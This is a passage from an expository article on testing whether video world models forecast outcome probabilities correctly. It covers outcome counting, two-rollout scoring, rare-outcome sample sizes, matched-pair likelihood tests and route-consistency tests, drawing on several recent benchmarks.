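No generator matched the true probabilities throughout. The eleven generators had an average error of 31.2. Even a perfect model would average 8.3 with so few videos per scene, but each generator's error was well above what chance could explain. Doubling the number of rollouts hardly changed the error, although it produced more of the possible outcomes.

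The labels are the weakest part of the test. Gemini and a panel of seven people agreed on 81% of the 888 videos where both gave a clear answer. But random mislabelling would usually make a collapsed model look better. If a model's coin always lands heads and a fifth of the labels are wrong, the measured error is 30 percentage points instead of 50. Systematic mislabelling could raise or lower the measured error.

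The labels also don't record how an outcome came about. A video in which a spinning wheel jumps abruptly to blue is still labeled blue, so someone has to watch the videos as well.

### Good frequencies in one scene, collapse in another

The fork with the ball is a real test scene in *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026), a smaller benchmark with nine scenes. Each of six commercial and open models generated 32 videos of each scene. In HappyHorse's videos of the fork, the ball went left 15 times and right 15 times, and two videos were unreadable. But when the scene was a draw from 20 numbered lottery balls, the same number came up in all 25 of its readable videos. In Veo 3.1's videos, a person walking to a T-junction turned the same way all 32 times, and a rolled die landed on the same face every time.

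A good result in one scene is therefore weak evidence about the next. Results also depend on sampler settings. Sadeghi and colleagues had Cosmos 3 generate videos of a die roll and varied the strength of guidance, which pushes a video towards its text prompt. At the weakest setting, only 66% of the videos were readable, but the frequencies of the outcomes were compatible with a fair die. At the strongest, every video was readable and the error rose from 0.17 to 0.51. Like a low sampling temperature, strong guidance gave cleaner videos with less variety.

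Correct frequencies also have to depend on the scene. Pu and colleagues tested this with a pencil that a hand lets go of. An upright pencil should fall left half the time, and one already leaning left should always fall left. They fine-tuned five copies of the generator Wan2.2 on videos of falling pencils, changing only the share that fell left:

| Left falls in training | Upright pencil fell left | Left-leaning pencil fell left |
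|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 74% | 81% |
| 80% | 98% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct answer | 50% | 100% |

Models trained on more left falls predicted more left falls in both scenes, and none of them got both scenes right. They learned roughly how often pencils fall left overall, but not enough about how that chance depends on the pencil in the picture. This may help explain why world models trained mostly on successful robots overestimate how often robots succeed.

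### Scoring two rollouts instead of one

Counting works only for scenes with a few recognisable endings. *What One Sample Cannot See* (Li and Wang, 2026) shows that for other scenes, two rollouts and a recording can be enough to remove a collapsed model's advantage. The paper studies Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares one generated video with one recording of a real experiment. CogVideoX, a video diffusion model, scores better on it with two denoising steps (0.356) than with 50 (0.301), even though the two-step videos are blurred and stop moving too early.

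Most of the score depends on whether the same parts of the picture move in the predicted and real videos. If neither video shows any motion in a frame, that frame gets full marks. Li and Wang calculate that if a moving prediction would overlap the real motion by 30% on average, a model scores higher by showing a still picture unless the chance of motion is above 77%. The score can therefore favor a still picture even when the model predicts that motion is more likely than not.

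Their remedy is to generate two independent videos, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and subtract half the distance between them:

$$\tfrac12\big[d(x_1,y)+d(x_2,y)\big]-\tfrac12\,d(x_1,x_2)$$

where $y$ is the recording and lower is better. The subtraction does for whole videos what the discount for spread does in CRPS. Li and Wang turned this into a new benchmark score, for which higher is better. On it, CogVideoX drops from 0.737 to 0.607 when the number of steps falls from 50 to two. All five models they tested got worse with two steps.

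Physics-IQ includes a second recording of each experiment, which Li and Wang treated as the output of a model that always predicts that exact video. This model gets 1.000 on the original benchmark, far above any generator, but 0.589 under the new score, below every generator and setting in their comparison. The video contains no errors, but a forecast that allows only one future is poor when several are possible.

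### How many rollouts a rare outcome needs

Two rollouts per scene can expose a general lack of variety, but not the absence of an outcome that should occur once in a hundred rollouts. In Sadeghi and colleagues' roulette scene, one of the 37 pockets is green. A perfect model would produce an average of 0.86 green results in 32 videos, and none 42% of the time. HappyHorse produced none in 31 readable videos, which doesn't show that it underproduces green. Cosmos 3 produced six in 12, which is clearly too many.

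If an outcome has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent rollouts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an outcome has a small probability $p$ of occurring in each rollout, it takes about $3/p$ rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Measuring how often it occurs takes far more, because the standard error of the estimate after $n$ rollouts, as a fraction of $p$, is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$.

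| True probability | Rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Rollouts for a standard error of a tenth of $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 100 |
| 1 in 37 | 110 | 3,600 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 99,900 |

Sadeghi and colleagues' main experiment used 1,728 videos in total, across six models and nine scenes. Measuring a single 1% failure rate this precisely would take almost six times as many.

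Even common outcomes need many rollouts to test. With 32 videos, Sadeghi and colleagues' test has an 80% chance of detecting a faulty fork only if the split is 74–26 or more uneven. Detecting a 60–40 split with the same reliability takes about 200 videos. When they ran the generator SeeDance again at a higher resolution, its error at the fork fell from 0.19 to 0.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

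Likelihood has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on the model generating the rare outcome. Given a recording in which the ball lands on green, a correct model loses $\log_2 37 = 5.2$ bits on the outcome, while a model that gives green one chance in a million loses 20, so one recording is enough to reveal the mistake. The opposite mistake is harder to see, because a model that gives green a 50% chance loses only 1 bit on that recording, and its excess loss appears in recordings of red and black. In both cases, someone has to separate the few bits about the outcome from the thousands that describe the pixels.

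### Matched pairs of clips

The solution is to compare two clips that differ only in the event of interest. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *LikePhys* to test whether video diffusion models favour possible events over impossible ones. They rendered pairs of short videos in the graphics program Blender, using the same objects, textures, lighting and camera for both. One video in each pair obeys the laws of physics and the other breaks one of them, such as when a ball bounces higher than the height it fell from or an object loses its shadow.

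There are twelve types of scene, each with ten variations. For each pair, the test:

1. adds the same random noise to both videos, at ten different noise levels;
2. has the model predict the noise, and averages its squared error for each video;
3. counts a mistake if the impossible video has an error as low as or lower than the possible one's.

A model's score is its percentage of mistakes, so guessing would give 50%.

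To see why pairing helps, split a clip's log-likelihood into a part $a$ for textures, lighting and camera noise, and a part $m$ for the motion of the objects. For a possible clip $x^+$ and an impossible clip $x^-$,

$$\log p(x^+)-\log p(x^-)=\big[a(x^+)-a(x^-)\big]+\big[m(x^+)-m(x^-)\big]$$

If the clips look alike, the first bracket is close to zero. In the earlier example of the ball behind the robot arm, a 1,843-bit penalty for misjudged sensor noise outweighed a 20-bit penalty for the vanishing ball. In a matched pair, one clip would show the ball reappearing and the other would not. Both would have the same sensor-noise penalty, which would cancel, so the comparison would depend on the 20 bits.

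Pairing also lets us compare models when they use different tokenisers or some report looser bounds than others. The test compares the two losses within each model, so the percentages of mistakes are comparable across models even when the losses are not. The test also examines the probability of impossible clips, which held-out likelihood never measures directly.

These are the results for six of the twelve models, with two of the scene types:

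| Model | All scenes | Pendulum | Waving cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan T2V | 43.6% | 21.7% | 77.1% |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion parameters | 43.8% | 13.3% | 34.3% |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 43.8% | 31.7% | 22.9% |
| LTX | 44.7% | 68.3% | 48.6% |
| Mochi | 51.9% | 65.0% | 82.9% |
| AnimateDiff | 60.8% | 51.7% | 78.6% |

On average, even the best model is only slightly better than guessing. Error rates far above 50% are stranger, because random guessing would be wrong only half the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some impossible events are easier to model. In some of the impossible cloth videos, for example, part of the cloth freezes, and still cloth is presumably easier to denoise than fluttering cloth. If so, the first bracket in the equation isn't quite zero, because the two clips match in texture and lighting but not in the amount of motion.

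Yuan and colleagues also had people rate the physics in 120 generated videos per model. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, was 0.44 between the ratings and the likelihood test. If there are no ties, the two rankings put about 72% of pairs of models in the same order. VideoPhy, a judge model trained on human ratings, reached 0.39. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so the likelihood test's lead is about two pairs. The test did as well as a trained judge without using any generated videos, which is encouraging, but it didn't clearly do better.

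A model can assign the possible clip a higher probability in every pair and still generate bad rollouts. Suppose it assigns each possible clip eight times the probability of each impossible one, but there are a thousand times as many impossible clips. The model would pass every comparison, yet more than 99% of its rollouts would be impossible.

Testing the fork requires a different kind of pair, because both outcomes are possible. One could compare a recording of the ball going left with its mirror image. If the scene is symmetrical and the model otherwise treats left and right alike, the difference in log-likelihood is the log of the odds the model gives to left over right. This difference should be zero, but it would be about 20 bits for the model that always sends the ball left. The test requires reasonably accurate likelihoods, because here the size of the difference matters as well as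 its sign.

### A model judging its own videos

If the denoising loss can distinguish possible from impossible videos, a generator could use it to choose among its own rollouts. In *Proprio*, Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues (2026) first checked this on pairs of a real video and a physically wrong one that the model had generated. The loss favoured the real video in 82% of pairs. The two videos in each pair aren't matched in appearance, so the figure may partly reflect differences unrelated to physics. Because large static areas dilute the signal, Hassan and colleagues also calculated a version of the loss that gives more weight to moving areas.

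Choosing or refining videos this way raised one generator's Physics-IQ score from 32.2 to 37.5. Li and Wang's results make that gain hard to interpret, because the same benchmark gives higher scores when rollouts are alike. Human raters preferred the chosen or refined videos in about two thirds of comparisons, which is better evidence that the physics improved. But if the loss is even slightly lower when the ball goes left, a program that always keeps the video with the lowest loss will keep far too many videos in which the ball goes left.

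The denoising loss may also understate what these models have learned. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that a linear classifier trained on the internal states of video diffusion models distinguishes possible from impossible videos with about 81% accuracy. The test videos differ from those Yuan and colleagues used, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Different routes to the same state

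A world model should also give the same forecast for the same situation, however that situation arose. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with taxi rides in Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on sequences containing a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" and "north". The training data did not include the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

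One of their tests takes two different routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Another takes two different situations and measures how many of the continuations that should distinguish them the model gets right. They compared these with the usual test, whether the model's most probable next turn is legal:

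| Routes used in training | Next turn is legal | Same situation, same continuations | Distinguishing continuations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% |

(The first column is rounded, since no model was perfect.)

In ordinary use, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible, but it did much worse when Vafa and colleagues forced detours on it. The share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66% when the model had a 1% chance at each turn of having to take the legal direction it ranked lowest. With a 10% chance, the share fell to 6%. The random-walk model still completed 74% of its routes with a 75% chance of a random legal turn at every step.

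Vafa and colleagues use a board game to show how a one-step test can miss this. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh uses no information about the board, but its prediction is a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until one of the columns fills up.

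The taxi result is not direct evidence against likelihood, because checking whether the top prediction is legal is a much cruder test. Still, it resembles the theory for likelihood, in which perfect one-step prediction guarantees the correct map but nearly perfect prediction does not. Failing the same-situation test does not always matter in practice, since the random-walk model failed it half the time and still performed well on detours. The models were also small and date from 2024, so the results give little evidence of what current models can do.

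The same test would be useful for video. Suppose a robot puts a cup in a drawer with its left hand in one recording and its right hand in another. A world model should predict the same contents when the drawer opens. One could score the same continuation after both histories, which again cancels most of the pixel detail, or count how often the cup is in the drawer in rollouts from each.

### Matching the test to the fault

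What these tests add to average likelihood and to watching single rollouts depends on the fault:

| Fault | Average likelihood | Watching single rollouts | More sensitive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball always goes left | Too few bits to notice | Misses it | Count outcomes; ten rollouts are enough |
| A ball vanishes behind the robot arm | Too few bits to notice | Catches it if the rater follows the ball | A matched pair with and without the ball |
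| A 1% outcome never occurs | Too few bits to notice | Misses it | Compare likelihoods on a recording of the outcome, or count several hundred rollouts |
| The forecast depends on which hand put the cup away | Misses it if recordings rarely open the drawer | Misses it unless the rater sees both histories | The same continuation after both histories |

The choice of test also depends on access to the model. Anyone who can generate videos with a model can count outcomes, so Pu and colleagues and Sadeghi and colleagues could test commercial systems. Matched pairs require the model's loss, which developers of closed models don't usually provide. Yuan and colleagues suggest that those developers run the matched-pair test themselves to choose between checkpoints before a release.
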